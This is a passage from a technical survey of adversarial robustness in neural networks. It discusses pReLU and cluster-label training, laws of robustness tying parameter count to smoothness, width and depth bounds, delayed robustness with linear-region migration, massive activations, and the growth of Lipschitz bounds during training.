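Experiments succeed under much milder conditions. In Min and Vidal's simulations with 1,000 dimensions, ten clusters and $\alpha=0.1$, networks with random initial weights of scale $10^{-7}$ converged to the separate-feature function within about 600 steps, a little longer than networks whose initial weights were nudged towards the centers. In the earlier 2024 paper, the dominant units lined up with the two class averages when $p=1$ and covered all ten centers when $p=3$.

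### Which parts of the recipe matter?

Min and Vidal also tested whether simpler changes would make the network robust. They used 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, for which the theory predicts a flip distance of 0.22 for the averaged network and 0.71 for the best classifier. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier did not become robust. Only pReLU with $p=3$ came close to the optimum.

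The division by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$ was essential for robustness. Without it, the network can still compute exactly the same functions, because the output weights can absorb the factor, but gradient descent found a fragile one. Raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.01 to 0.5 also made pReLU fragile, although it still fitted the training data perfectly. This agrees with Melamed and colleagues' finding that initial weights in directions outside the data survive training.

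### What happens on images?

Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units and ordinary, larger initial weights on MNIST. The table gives the percentage accuracy in recognizing the ten digits, averaged over five runs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image has a length of about 9.

| Perturbation | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=3$ | $p=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
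| Length up to 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| Length up to 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |
| Up to 0.1 per pixel | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |

The gains are large and come with almost no loss of accuracy, but the theory doesn't explain them. Each digit is its own class here, so there are no clusters with a shared label to average, and the initial weights weren't small. In a second task, telling even digits from odd ones, the pReLU network was again more robust, but its units did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal found that its hidden activations varied in more directions than those of the ReLU network, and suspect that this explains the gain.

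Some of the gain could also come from weaker attacks. The reported attacks follow the gradient, and a power activation has a very small gradient wherever a unit is barely active. Attacks that don't use gradients would help settle this.

Min and Vidal also tested pReLU on features that a pretrained network extracted from Caltech256 images, after merging the dataset's 256 object classes into ten arbitrary groups. Accuracy and robustness both rose with $p$. This test is closer to the theory because the features of each original class do form clusters.

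### Labels that name the clusters

Li and colleagues kept the ReLU and changed the labels instead. They labeled each training example with the index of its cluster and gave the network one output $f_j$ per cluster, each with its own small group of hidden units. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which compares the correct label with the probabilities computed from the outputs. Adding the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative clusters recovers the original two classes.

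They proved that every unit's weight vector then approaches a multiple of its own cluster's center. The resulting two-class classifier is almost perfectly accurate and withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ for centers of length $\sqrt d$, the best possible order. The result requires the same conditions as their averaging theorem, including the demanding ones on $d$ and $n$, except that the minimum training time is $k^8$ times as long, or $10^8$ times for ten clusters.

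The separate features aren't enough by themselves, as the unthresholded network showed. The conversion to probabilities supplies the rest. A probability is proportional to $e^{f_j}$, so the sign of the two-class output is the sign of

$$\sum_{j\in J_+}e^{f_j(x)}-\sum_{j\in J_-}e^{f_j(x)},$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the positive and negative clusters. Once the outputs are large, the largest term dominates, and many slightly raised outputs can't outvote it. The most accurate classifier in Min and Vidal's analysis is a difference of exponentials of the same form.

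However, more detailed labels don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed a network that identifies every cluster correctly with almost no loss but still fails at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Each of its units combines its own center with the sum of all the centers in its class. The theorem therefore still depends on gradient descent learning separate features instead of these combined ones.

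In the experiments, training with ten labels produced separate features. On artificial data and on pretrained CIFAR-10 features, each group of units had high cosine similarity with its own class and low similarity with the others. Training with ten labels also improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and artificial data.

Those robustness tests computed the two-class output by adding and subtracting the raw outputs $f_j$, whereas the theorem uses the probabilities. For perfectly specialized ReLU units, using the raw outputs again gives the unthresholded network. With ten clusters, its flip distance at a center is 41 percent of the center's length, compared with 32 percent for the averaged network and up to 71 percent for the classifier that uses probabilities. The artificial-data test may therefore understate the robustness of the theorem's classifier.

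### What stops the units from averaging?

With two-class labels and the ReLU, nothing favors one cluster over another, but with pReLU, each unit's random initial weights put it slightly closer to one center, and the activation amplifies that difference.

Whether any unit covers a given cluster also depends on chance, so the network needs spare width. In Min and Vidal's experiment with 12 positive clusters, a width of 200 gives about 100 positive units. If each unit is equally likely to start closest to any of the 12 centers, the probability of missing at least one center is about 0.2 percent. With only 20 positive units, the network would miss about two of the 12 centers on average.

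With cluster labels, specialization does not depend on chance. At the start of training with ten clusters, all ten probabilities are 0.1. Examples from a unit's own cluster therefore pull it with strength 0.9, and examples from any other cluster that activate it push it away with strength 0.1, even if they belong to the same class. The units specialize because each cluster has its own label, and one group of units per cluster is enough. However, someone has to know the clusters and label them.

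### Clusters that overlap or are unknown

Both theorems assume orthogonal centers. If two centers of opposite classes have cosine similarity $\rho$, the largest perturbation radius that any classifier can withstand at both is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ times their length, regardless of activation or labelling scheme. This factor is 0.5 for $\rho=0.5$ and 0.22 for $\rho=0.9$.

Overlap within a class makes it harder for pReLU to separate features. In the early phase, gradient flow turns a positive unit so as to increase the sum of $\cos^p$ over the positive centers. For two centers with cosine $\rho$, the direction halfway between them is unstable only if

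$$p>\frac{2}{1-\rho}.$$

Orthogonal centers require $p>2$, as in the theorem, while a cosine of 0.5 between centers requires $p>4$ and a cosine of 0.9 requires $p>20$. But $p$ can't be very large, because the early pull of a center on a neuron is proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. At an initial cosine of 0.03, which is typical in 1,000 dimensions, this factor is about $10^{-3}$ for $p=3$ and $10^{-29}$ for $p=20$, so training with $p=20$ would never start. pReLU can be used without knowing the clusters, but it can separate only those that point in clearly different directions.

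Labels could in principle separate overlapping clusters, though the theorem doesn't cover that case. Real images rarely come with labels for all the features that matter. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which labeling object parts made recognition systems substantially more robust, so useful labels may not have to match the clusters exactly. One could also look for clusters in a pretrained model's features. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, seek robustness guarantees for features that follow a mixture of clusters only approximately.

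Other methods add a term to the training loss that acts on the gradient, so they need neither clusters nor adversarial examples. *DeepDefense* (2025) pushes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to be parallel to the input. At a cluster center, the pReLU network with separate features already has this property, whereas the averaged network's gradient has a cosine of only 0.14 with the input when there are 50 clusters per class. The property can hold only near the data, because a function whose gradient is parallel to the input everywhere depends only on the input's length.

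The argument in *DeepDefense* also covers only perturbations orthogonal to the input. In the cluster model, an orthogonal perturbation must have length 1 to fool the separate-feature network at a cluster center, while an unrestricted one needs a length of only 0.71. *GrokAlign* (2025) similarly aligns the network's input gradients with the training points. It reports that under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, robustness appears late in training as the gradients shrink.

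## Do wider and deeper networks resist perturbations better?

Extra width gave pReLU networks a better chance of covering every cluster, but theorists disagree about whether size helps in general. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a two-layer network can fit noisy data smoothly only if it is wide. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites two papers from 2021 with opposing results. Huang and colleagues, in *Exploring architectural ingredients of adversarially robust deep neural networks*, found that lazily trained networks become less robust as they grow wider or deeper, and Wu and colleagues found the same for width. The conjecture concerns the smoothest fit that a network of a given size can compute, while the opposing results are upper bounds on the sensitivity of lazily trained networks, so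 they conflict less directly than they seem to.

### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version of the conjecture for almost any kind of model. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions with a training error clearly below the noise variance. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

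$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The inputs have length about 1 here and the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$. Two typical inputs are 1.4 apart, so any function that fits labels of $+1$ and $-1$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4.

A two-layer network has about $md$ parameters, which turns the bound into $\sqrt{n/m}$, the form of the original conjecture. For a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, the law gives:

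| Parameters | Width of a two-layer network | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 32 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1 |

About a million parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs $d$ times as many, which amounts to one hidden unit per example.

The proof works by counting functions. If a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is fixed before the data are drawn, then in high dimensions its output is close to its mean at almost every input, and the probability that it differs from the mean by 1 or more is about $e^{-d/L^2}$, ignoring constants. This concentration property is the isoperimetry in the paper's title. Suppose the labels are random signs. To fit them, the function must deviate from its mean by at least 1 at every example labeled $+1$ if the mean is zero or below, and at every example labeled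 $-1$ if the mean is positive. In both cases this is about half of the $n$ inputs, so the function fits the data with a probability of only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.

With $L=10$ in the example, that probability is $e^{-10{,}000{,}000}$. If we round each parameter to a limited precision and ignore logarithms, a model with a million parameters can compute about $e^{1{,}000{,}000}$ noticeably different functions. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most $e^{-9{,}000{,}000}$. A fit becomes possible only when $nd/L^2$ falls to about $p$, which happens at $L\approx32$. If the labels consist of a target plus noise, a training error below the noise level forces the outputs to correlate with the noise, and the same counting argument applies.

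The table shows how the bound scales, but the proven bound is much weaker. With the constants in Bubeck and Sellke's proof, the 32 in the first row drops to about 0.3, below the trivial bound of 1.4.

The scaling can't be improved much, because Bubeck and Sellke also constructed functions that nearly reach it. Placing a smooth bump of the right sign at each example takes $n(d+1)$ parameters and keeps the Lipschitz constant bounded. With fewer parameters, the construction first projects the inputs onto $p/n$ dimensions. For 100 million parameters, that leaves 100 of the 1,000 dimensions. Distances between examples shrink to about 32 percent of their original size, so the bumps become 3.2 times as steep, in line with the table.

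Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj used two-layer ReLU networks with one unit per example, each of the form $10\,y_i\,\sigma(x_i^\top x-0.9)$. Each unit is active only near its own example, and the network's Lipschitz constant on the sphere is 10 regardless of the number of examples. This is the thresholded network from the comparison of cluster networks, with single examples in place of clusters.

### When does the law apply?

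The law requires label noise because, without it, a small smooth model might equal the target function. It also assumes concentrated inputs, although *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends it to other distributions.

The proof also assumes that the weights grow at most polynomially with $n$ and $d$. Otherwise a single parameter of unlimited size could index an enormous list of functions, and the parameter count would not limit how many functions the network could represent. Bubeck and Sellke used a very complicated activation to build a three-layer network that evades the law in this way.

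For two-layer networks the assumption may be unnecessary. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) claims to prove this for ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, with the loss of only a logarithmic factor. When an input crosses the boundary where a hidden unit switches on, the slope of the function jumps. Units with other boundaries can't cancel that jump along the whole boundary, and the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't jump by more than $2L$. A bound on the Lipschitz constant therefore limits the effective weights by itself. The same argument shows that units sharing a boundary count as one, so 10,000 hidden units that share 100 boundaries have the same bound as 100 units. The question remains largely open for smooth activations, because their units have no kinks to compare.

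Bubeck and Sellke also derived a bound for networks with $D$ layers, $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$. The factor $D$ almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays polynomially bounded. Otherwise the bound favors depth, since ten layers would lower it by a factor of 3.2, but they know of no deep network that benefits from this.

As a rough check on real data, they compared the law with earlier experiments on adversarially trained MNIST networks. Accuracy on perturbed images jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about 3 million. If MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, $nd$ is between 1 and 10 million. They call this comparison highly speculative, and the tenfold range for the dimension makes agreement easy to find. The experiments also measured test accuracy when the change to each pixel was limited, not a Lipschitz constant.

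### Size is necessary but not sufficient

The law rules out smooth fits by small models but doesn't determine which fit a large model will learn. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments, even networks with more than enough units for a thresholded fit were easy to fool. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise.

In 1,000 dimensions, the probability that a random input activates at least one unit of the thresholded network above is below $10^{-350}$, even with a million units. The network fits every noisy label, yet its average gradient is practically zero, so the law can't extend to sensitivity for all functions.

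It does extend to many lazy models, whose kernels are too broad to produce such narrow bumps. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, proved lower bounds on their sensitivity for inputs on the unit sphere and noisy labels. Up to logarithms, a model that fits a constant share of the noise has at least this sensitivity:

| Model | Setting | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
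| Random features or tangent model, infinite width | Fewer examples than dimensions | $\sqrt n$ |
| Random features, finite width | $m$ and $d$ of the same order | $\sqrt n$ |
| Tangent model, finite width | $m$ and $d$ of the same order, $n$ at least as large | $\sqrt{n/m}$ |

The $\sqrt n$ arises for the same reason as in the earlier linear example of benign overfitting, where fitting each noisy label added a nearly orthogonal vector to the weights. Infinitely wide ReLU models have a kernel with a linear part, so they fit much of the noise in the same way.

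For 500 examples with random labels in 1,000 dimensions, $\sqrt n$ is about 22. The smallest linear fit has a sensitivity of about 32. The fit of the infinitely wide ReLU tangent model has a sensitivity of about 10, so infinite width doesn't bring the sensitivity close to 1.

A different activation can reduce the sensitivity. Dohmatob's infinite-width theorem excludes the absolute value, $\sigma(t)=|t|$, because this activation's kernel has no linear part. On the same data, the infinitely wide tangent model with this activation fits the noise mainly with terms proportional to $y_i(x_i^\top x)^2$. Each term is large at its own example but has a small gradient at most other inputs, and the sensitivity is only about 0.9.

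This example also helps explain a result that seems to conflict with Dohmatob's. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bombari and colleagues (2023) proved that having enough parameters guarantees a smooth fit in the tangent regime, but not for random features. Both results can hold if they concern different activations.

The bound $\sqrt{n/m}$ for finite tangent models falls with width, but it is only a lower bound, so sensitivity itself need not fall. At infinite width the bound would shrink to zero, while the stronger theorem for $n<d$ still gives $\sqrt n$.

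Dohmatob's experiments show a clearer effect of size. In a tangent model with $d=50$ and $m=40$, the sensitivity rose sharply near $n=2{,}000$, where the number of examples equals the number of trainable weights. At that point the model has just enough weights to fit the labels, and those weights must be very large. For random features, Dohmatob proved that the ratio of sensitivity to $\sqrt n$ diverges at $n=m$. A ridge penalty lowered the sensitivity and removed the peaks. Widening an unpenalized model on a fixed dataset can therefore make it more sensitive at first and then less sensitive.

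### Bounds for deep lazy networks

Zhu and colleagues also predict that sensitivity rises and then falls with width, but for a different reason. They measured the average first-order change in the output when the input moves to a random point within a small radius. For a network with one output and input dimension $d$, this is about $0.8/\sqrt d$ times the average worst-case change, or about 35 times smaller for a 784-pixel image. The two measures are proportional when $d$ is fixed, so comparisons between widths and depths apply to both.

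They derived upper bounds for ReLU networks without biases, with $L$ layers of weights, $o$ outputs and inputs of length 1, under three common ways of drawing the initial weights. The table gives each bound per unit of radius. The last column gives the directly calculated root mean square change in the output at initialization, per unit length of perturbation.

| Initialization | Variance of the weights: first, middle, last layer | Bound, up to a constant | At initialization |
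|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $1/d,\ 1/m,\ 1/m$ | $\left(\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}\right)2^{-(L-2)/2}$ | $\sqrt{o/(2d)}\;2^{-(L-2)/2}$ |
| He | $2/d,\ 2/m,\ 2/m$ | $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}$ | $\sqrt{2o/d}$ |
| NTK | $2/m,\ 2/m,\ 1/o$ | $\sqrt{L^3m/o}\;e^{-m/L^3}+1$ | $1$ |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that increasing width first hurts robustness and then helps it, while increasing depth helps under LeCun initialization but hurts under the other two. In their bounds, the effect of width reverses at $L^3/2$ for a network with $L$ layers, which is 500 for ten layers. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so whether a network is "under-parameterized" in this sense has little to do with whether it can fit the data.

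The calculation behind the last column shows that the turning point isn't present at initialization. For a hidden unit with weights $w$ and a small change $v$ in its input, reversing the sign of $w$ switches the unit between active and inactive but leaves $(w^\top v)^2$ unchanged. The ReLU therefore removes exactly half of the mean squared change in each hidden layer. Under He initialization, multiplying by the next hidden layer's weights doubles what is left, so the mean squared change stays the same regardless of depth or width, and the term that rises and falls comes from looseness in the proof.

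The same calculation, applied to the input, gives the size of the output. In all three schemes, at every width and depth, a perturbation of 1 percent of the input's length changes the output by 1 percent in root mean square. A ten-layer LeCun network is the corresponding He network with the weights in every layer divided by $\sqrt2$. Its output and gradient are both 32 times smaller, but it predicts the same class for every input and has the same flip distance. Depth under LeCun initialization therefore helps only by shrinking the output, and doesn't make the predicted class harder to flip.

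The bounds that alarmed Huang and colleagues are even looser. Zhu and colleagues convert Huang and colleagues' bound to the same measure for the NTK scheme and get $2^{(3L-5)/2}\sqrt m$. For five layers and a width of 10,000, this is 3,200, but the actual value at initialization is 1. The bound of Wu and colleagues grows as $\sqrt{mL}$ and requires $m/(\ln m)^6\ge L^{12}$, which means about two trillion hidden units even for two layers. An upper bound that grows with width doesn't show that sensitivity grows. With one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues' bounds imply that even the worst-case Lipschitz constant at initialization doesn't grow with width. Training could still add sensitivity in wide networks, but showing this would require a lower bound.

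Zhu and colleagues tested their predictions on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10, training each network for 50 epochs. At every depth, the average change rose and then fell as width increased. This change increased with depth under He initialization and decreased with depth under LeCun initialization.

Because width has no such effect on untrained He networks, the rise and fall with width must come from training. One possible cause is a peak near the point where the network can just fit the data, as in Dohmatob's experiments, but the experiments here don't isolate it. The contrast between the initializations may have a simpler explanation. Zhu and colleagues note that deep LeCun networks are hard to train because the signal shrinks at each layer, and a network whose outputs stay small scores well on a measure that doesn't divide by output size.

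### Width outside the lazy regime

With much smaller initial weights, the same paper finds that width only helps. The theorem covers two-layer networks whose initial weights have standard deviation $m^{-c}$ with $c\ge1.5$, at widths far above $n^2$ and only early in training. For $c=2$, the bound on the average change falls roughly as $m^{-1.5}$. (The paper's remark gives $m^{-2.5}$, which leaves out the larger of two terms.)

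A bound this small means the network has hardly learned anything. For a ReLU network without biases, $f(x)=\nabla f(x)^\top x$, so at an input of length 1 the output can't exceed the length of the gradient. With 10 training examples, 784 dimensions, a width of 10,000 and the hidden constant set to 1, the theorem limits the average output to about 0.00002, though the labels are of order 1. The theorem therefore describes networks that are stable because their outputs are almost zero everywhere, and the outputs of wider networks are closer to zero because those networks start with smaller weights.

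In the accompanying MNIST experiment, two-layer networks with initial weights of scale $1/m^2$ had much smaller average changes than lazily trained ones, and the changes decreased with width. Those networks trained for 50 epochs, but their initial scale shrank as the width grew, so the experiment can't separate the effect of width from that of initialization. It also doesn't show how much of the difference was due to smaller outputs.

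### How far are trained classifiers from their decision boundaries?

Measuring the distance to the decision boundary avoids the problem of output scale. Von Berg and colleagues proved a law of robustness for this distance, averaged over inputs. If a classifier fits the training labels clearly better than any classifier in its class can predict new ones, its average distance is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

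as long as $p$ is at least $n$ and the dimension is high. They proved this for finite classes of classifiers, with $p$ standing for the logarithm of their number, and a similar law for continuous parameters that uses the output divided by the Lipschitz constant. In the earlier example with a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, a model with a million parameters has an average distance of at most about 0.03, or 3 percent of the input's length. That is $1/\sqrt d$, the same order as the flip distance of an untrained network. A billion parameters raise the limit to about 1.

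Von Berg and colleagues then trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained every network to at least 99 percent accuracy on the training set, then increased the radius of an attack until the prediction changed. The average radius needed to change a prediction grew with width, roughly as test accuracy did. The same trend appeared on MNIST in networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1.

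These experiments are better evidence than the bounds for lazy networks that width helps, because they compare trained networks that all fit the data and use a measure that does not depend on output scale. But an attack that misses the nearest boundary overestimates the distance to it. The wider networks were also more accurate, so width may have improved robustness by improving the fit to the task.

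They also don't show that the law itself determines the distance. From width 256 to 2,048, the number of weights in the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks rises from about 1.2 million to 36 million, and the law's upper limit rises about fivefold, but the measured distance leveled off. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks were approaching the best classifier they could reach, which also has a limited distance to the boundary. The networks' test accuracy was only about 50 percent, so other architectures might not reach the same plateau.

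## How does robustness change during real training runs?

Finding out when a network becomes robust requires testing it during training. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tested networks on adversarial examples throughout training, which continued long after the networks had fitted their data. Test accuracy levelled off early, but accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise much later. They called this "delayed robustness", and it resembles "grokking", in which a network fits its training set long before it predicts new examples well.

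### Robustness that arrives late

In the smallest experiment, a four-layer ReLU network with a width of 200 was trained on 1,000 MNIST images in batches of 200. Its accuracy under attack started to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the data, in a run of about 100,000 steps. A ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, also began to gain robustness on CIFAR-10 after about 10,000 steps. After 200,000 steps, it classified attacked images almost as accurately as unperturbed ones. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 on larger photographs and a 12-layer GPT trained on Shakespeare's text followed the same pattern.

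Humayun and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. They capped the change to each pixel at values from 0.03 to 0.20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.03 allows a perturbation of length 0.84 on an MNIST image, about 9 percent of the image's length. For the GPT, they perturbed the vectors that represent the characters, so the perturbed inputs don't correspond to any text.

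On MNIST, robustness emerged earlier in wider and deeper networks and with more training images, and later when the network had to memorize more randomly labelled images. Batch normalization, which recentres and rescales each unit's hidden sums using their mean and spread over a batch, had the largest effect. A convolutional network trained with it on CIFAR-10 did not show delayed robustness. Most modern image networks use batch normalization, so the "always" in the paper's title is too strong. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed, although it accepts that robustness can keep improving after validation performance levels off.

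Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced the late gain in robustness on 1,000 MNIST images. Their network had almost the same shape as the original, and its initial weights were twice the standard size. This shows that the effect is repeatable, but not that it extends far beyond the original conditions.

### Where do the linear regions go?

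A linear region of a ReLU network is a set of inputs that activate the same hidden units. The gradient is constant within a region and jumps at its edge, where a unit switches on or off. Local complexity is the density of these edges near a given input. To estimate it, Humayun and colleagues chose 25 random perpendicular directions and moved the input 0.005 forwards and backwards along each. They passed the resulting 50 points through the network and counted the hidden units that were active at some points and inactive at others.

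Local complexity usually fell, rose until the network had fitted the training data, and then fell again. The second fall always came before the late gain in robustness. During this fall, the region edges moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration. They counted regions in four equal-sized squares cut from the input space of one MNIST network late in training. The two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and the two further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

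The paper doesn't explain why migration starts so late. It does suggest that batch normalization works against migration because it places each unit's switching boundary as close as possible to the data, on average.

The measurement covers a much smaller neighbourhood than the attack, since a perturbation of length 0.84 reaches about 170 times as far from the image as the 50 test points. Humayun and colleagues found similar trends with larger neighbourhoods, but counting few edges close to an image doesn't guarantee that an attack will cross few edges.

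### Do fewer regions near the data make a network robust?

Having fewer linear regions doesn't by itself make a network robust. The random linear function discussed under initialization has only one region, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, yet it is easy to fool. A robust network needs a small gradient relative to its output, or a slope that changes before the attacker reaches the decision boundary.

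In the example with 100 orthogonal clusters, however, local complexity does distinguish the fragile averaged network from the robust thresholded one. In the averaged network, every cluster center lies on the switching boundary of the opposite class's unit, so any move towards an opposing cluster activates that unit. In the thresholded network, the nearest switching boundary is at a distance of 50 from each center. If training moved a network from the averaged arrangement towards the thresholded one, its local complexity and vulnerability would both fall.

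Patel and Montúfar proved a general relation between the two quantities. Leaving out two correction terms, it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x)\|\le \frac{\max_\ell C_\ell}{Lc}\times\text{local complexity},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $c$ is a constant and $C_\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after layer $\ell$. (They define local complexity as an average over small random changes to the biases.) If $C_\ell$ stays fixed, lower local complexity forces down the upper limit on the mean gradient. But $C_\ell$ can grow during training. Multiplying the output weights by 10, for example, multiplies $C_\ell$ and the gradient by 10 without moving a single edge. Patel and Montúfar accordingly warn that the bound may not fully explain what happens during training.

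### Massive activations

A few activations in large networks grow to thousands of times the size of the others. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these massive activations cause region migration. Suppose a unit's weight vector has length 1, and its weight on an activation of size 1,000 is 0.1. That activation adds 100 to the unit's hidden sum. If the other activations together form a vector of length 10, they can change the sum by at most 10, so with a small bias the unit stays far from its switching boundary.

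Their theorem extends this to a whole network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. In every layer, one activation must dominate and every unit must give it enough weight. The theorem doesn't cover attention or normalization layers. It guarantees only that the network is linear around the input, and a linear network can still be fragile, as the random linear function shows.

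Fahradyan and colleagues tracked the three largest activations, local complexity and accuracy under attack during training. Their networks included a residual network on MNIST, a small GPT on Shakespeare and the language model Pythia 160M. In all of them, massive activations grew as local complexity fell and robustness rose. This happened relatively early in training in the Pythia models, so the delay was less evident. Fahradyan and colleagues suspect the change came earlier because the training set was much larger.

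To test for causation, the researchers set the largest activations of trained networks to zero. In the table, "consistency" is the percentage of predictions, right or wrong, that stayed the same under attack.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (image transformer) | None | 71.9 | 39.8 | 47.6 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4 | 21.9 | 62.0 |
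| Small GPT | None | 63.5 | 59.4 | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0 | 2.0 | 43.1 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2 | 6.6 | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1 | 1.0 | 3,256 |

Setting the same number of random activations to zero changed very little. This supports the claim that massive activations keep local complexity low in a finished network. The evidence on robustness is weaker, because zeroing the massive activations also damaged ordinary accuracy, and zeroing small random ones is a much milder disturbance. In a transformer, normalization makes removing a massive activation even more disruptive. If one activation is 6,000 and 767 others are around 1, normalization divides them all by about 217. Without the large one, it divides by about 1, so the next layer receives inputs about 200 times larger than in training.

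Fahradyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing massive activations with their average values barely affected performance. Making the same replacement under attack would better test whether these activations matter for robustness, and preventing them from growing during training would show whether delayed robustness depends on them. Activations that persist through all the layers can't be necessary for robustness in every case, because they faded from layer to layer in a network without residual connections, and the plain networks of Humayun and colleagues still became robust.

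### Were the attacks strong enough?

Near-equal accuracy with and without an attack is surprising after ordinary training, and an attack that gets weaker as training goes on could produce the same curve. Region migration makes this plausible because it flattens the function around the data and steepens it near the boundary. For example, if $f(x)=\tanh(kx)$ and the input is $x=1$, the true distance to the boundary is always 1, but the first-order flip distance rises from 1.8 for $k=1$ to about 1,100 for $k=5$. Relying on the gradient at the input would therefore make the function appear far more robust than before, even though the true distance had not changed.

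PGD with a per-pixel limit uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient doesn't stop it by itself, but rounding can. In single precision, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes inaccurate once the correct class's output leads by about 17, and it vanishes once the lead exceeds about 100. Outputs keep growing under this loss, so the problem would appear late in training. Outside MNIST, the attack of Humayun and colleagues was also limited by its step size. It took ten steps of 0.0156, which from an unperturbed image can change a pixel by at most 0.156, too little to reach the limits of 0.16 and 0.20.

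AutoAttack, a set of attacks, guards against some of these failures because one uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs and another, Square, needs no gradients. Humayun and colleagues found that robustness to AutoAttack also rose in a run with delayed generalization. Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout, with ten steps for each gradient-based attack and 2,000 queries for Square. They found late gains on MNIST when each pixel could change by at most 0.03, so vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain the whole effect there.

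For CIFAR-10, Fahradyan and colleagues limited perturbations to 0.0025 per pixel, about a twelfth of the smallest limit in the original experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which has 256 of them. The ViT Tiny in the table kept only 40 percent of its predictions under attack. If that test used the same limit, the network was still very fragile at the end of training, even after any late gain in robustness. Fahradyan and colleagues did not use the Square attack on the language models, so every attack on those models relied on gradients.

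### Why do Lipschitz bounds keep growing?

Long training also raises the usual upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. For a network without residual connections and with common activations such as the ReLU, this bound is the product of the layers' largest singular values, where a layer's largest singular value is the most that its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, modelled the bound's growth with a stochastic differential equation. The thesis chapter is also a joint paper with McDermott and others. For the bound $K$, the equation is

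$$d\ln K=\left(\mu+\kappa-\tfrac12\lambda^2\right)dt+\lambda\,dW.$$

The drift $\mu$ is the effect of the average loss gradient on the largest singular values. The term $\lambda\,dW$ is the random fluctuation from training on small batches, and $-\tfrac12\lambda^2$ comes from taking the logarithm. The remaining term, $\kappa$, is never negative, because random changes to a matrix raise its largest singular value on average. For example, the largest singular value of a single-column matrix is the column's length. If that length is 1, adding 0.1 or $-0.1$ along the column changes it by equal and opposite amounts, but adding either in a perpendicular direction raises it to about 1.005. Noise from small batches therefore keeps pushing the bound up even when the average gradient is close to zero.

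Luo compared the model with five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 30,000 steps, and the calculated and measured bounds agreed closely. The calculation used gradients recorded during the same runs, so the agreement shows that the equation correctly converts weight updates into changes in the bound, but not that the model can forecast a run. After 344,370 steps in a longer CIFAR-10 run, the network classified 99.996 percent of training images and 68.5 percent of test images correctly, and the bound was still rising slowly. The drift had the largest influence overall, but $\kappa$ was still significant near convergence.

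The bound can grow without flip distances shrinking. If every weight in a five-layer ReLU network without biases grows by 10 percent, the bound, the outputs and the input gradients all grow by 61 percent, and the flip distances stay the same. The bound can also be far above the true Lipschitz constant. If one layer stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse, their effects cancel, but the product of their largest singular values is 100.

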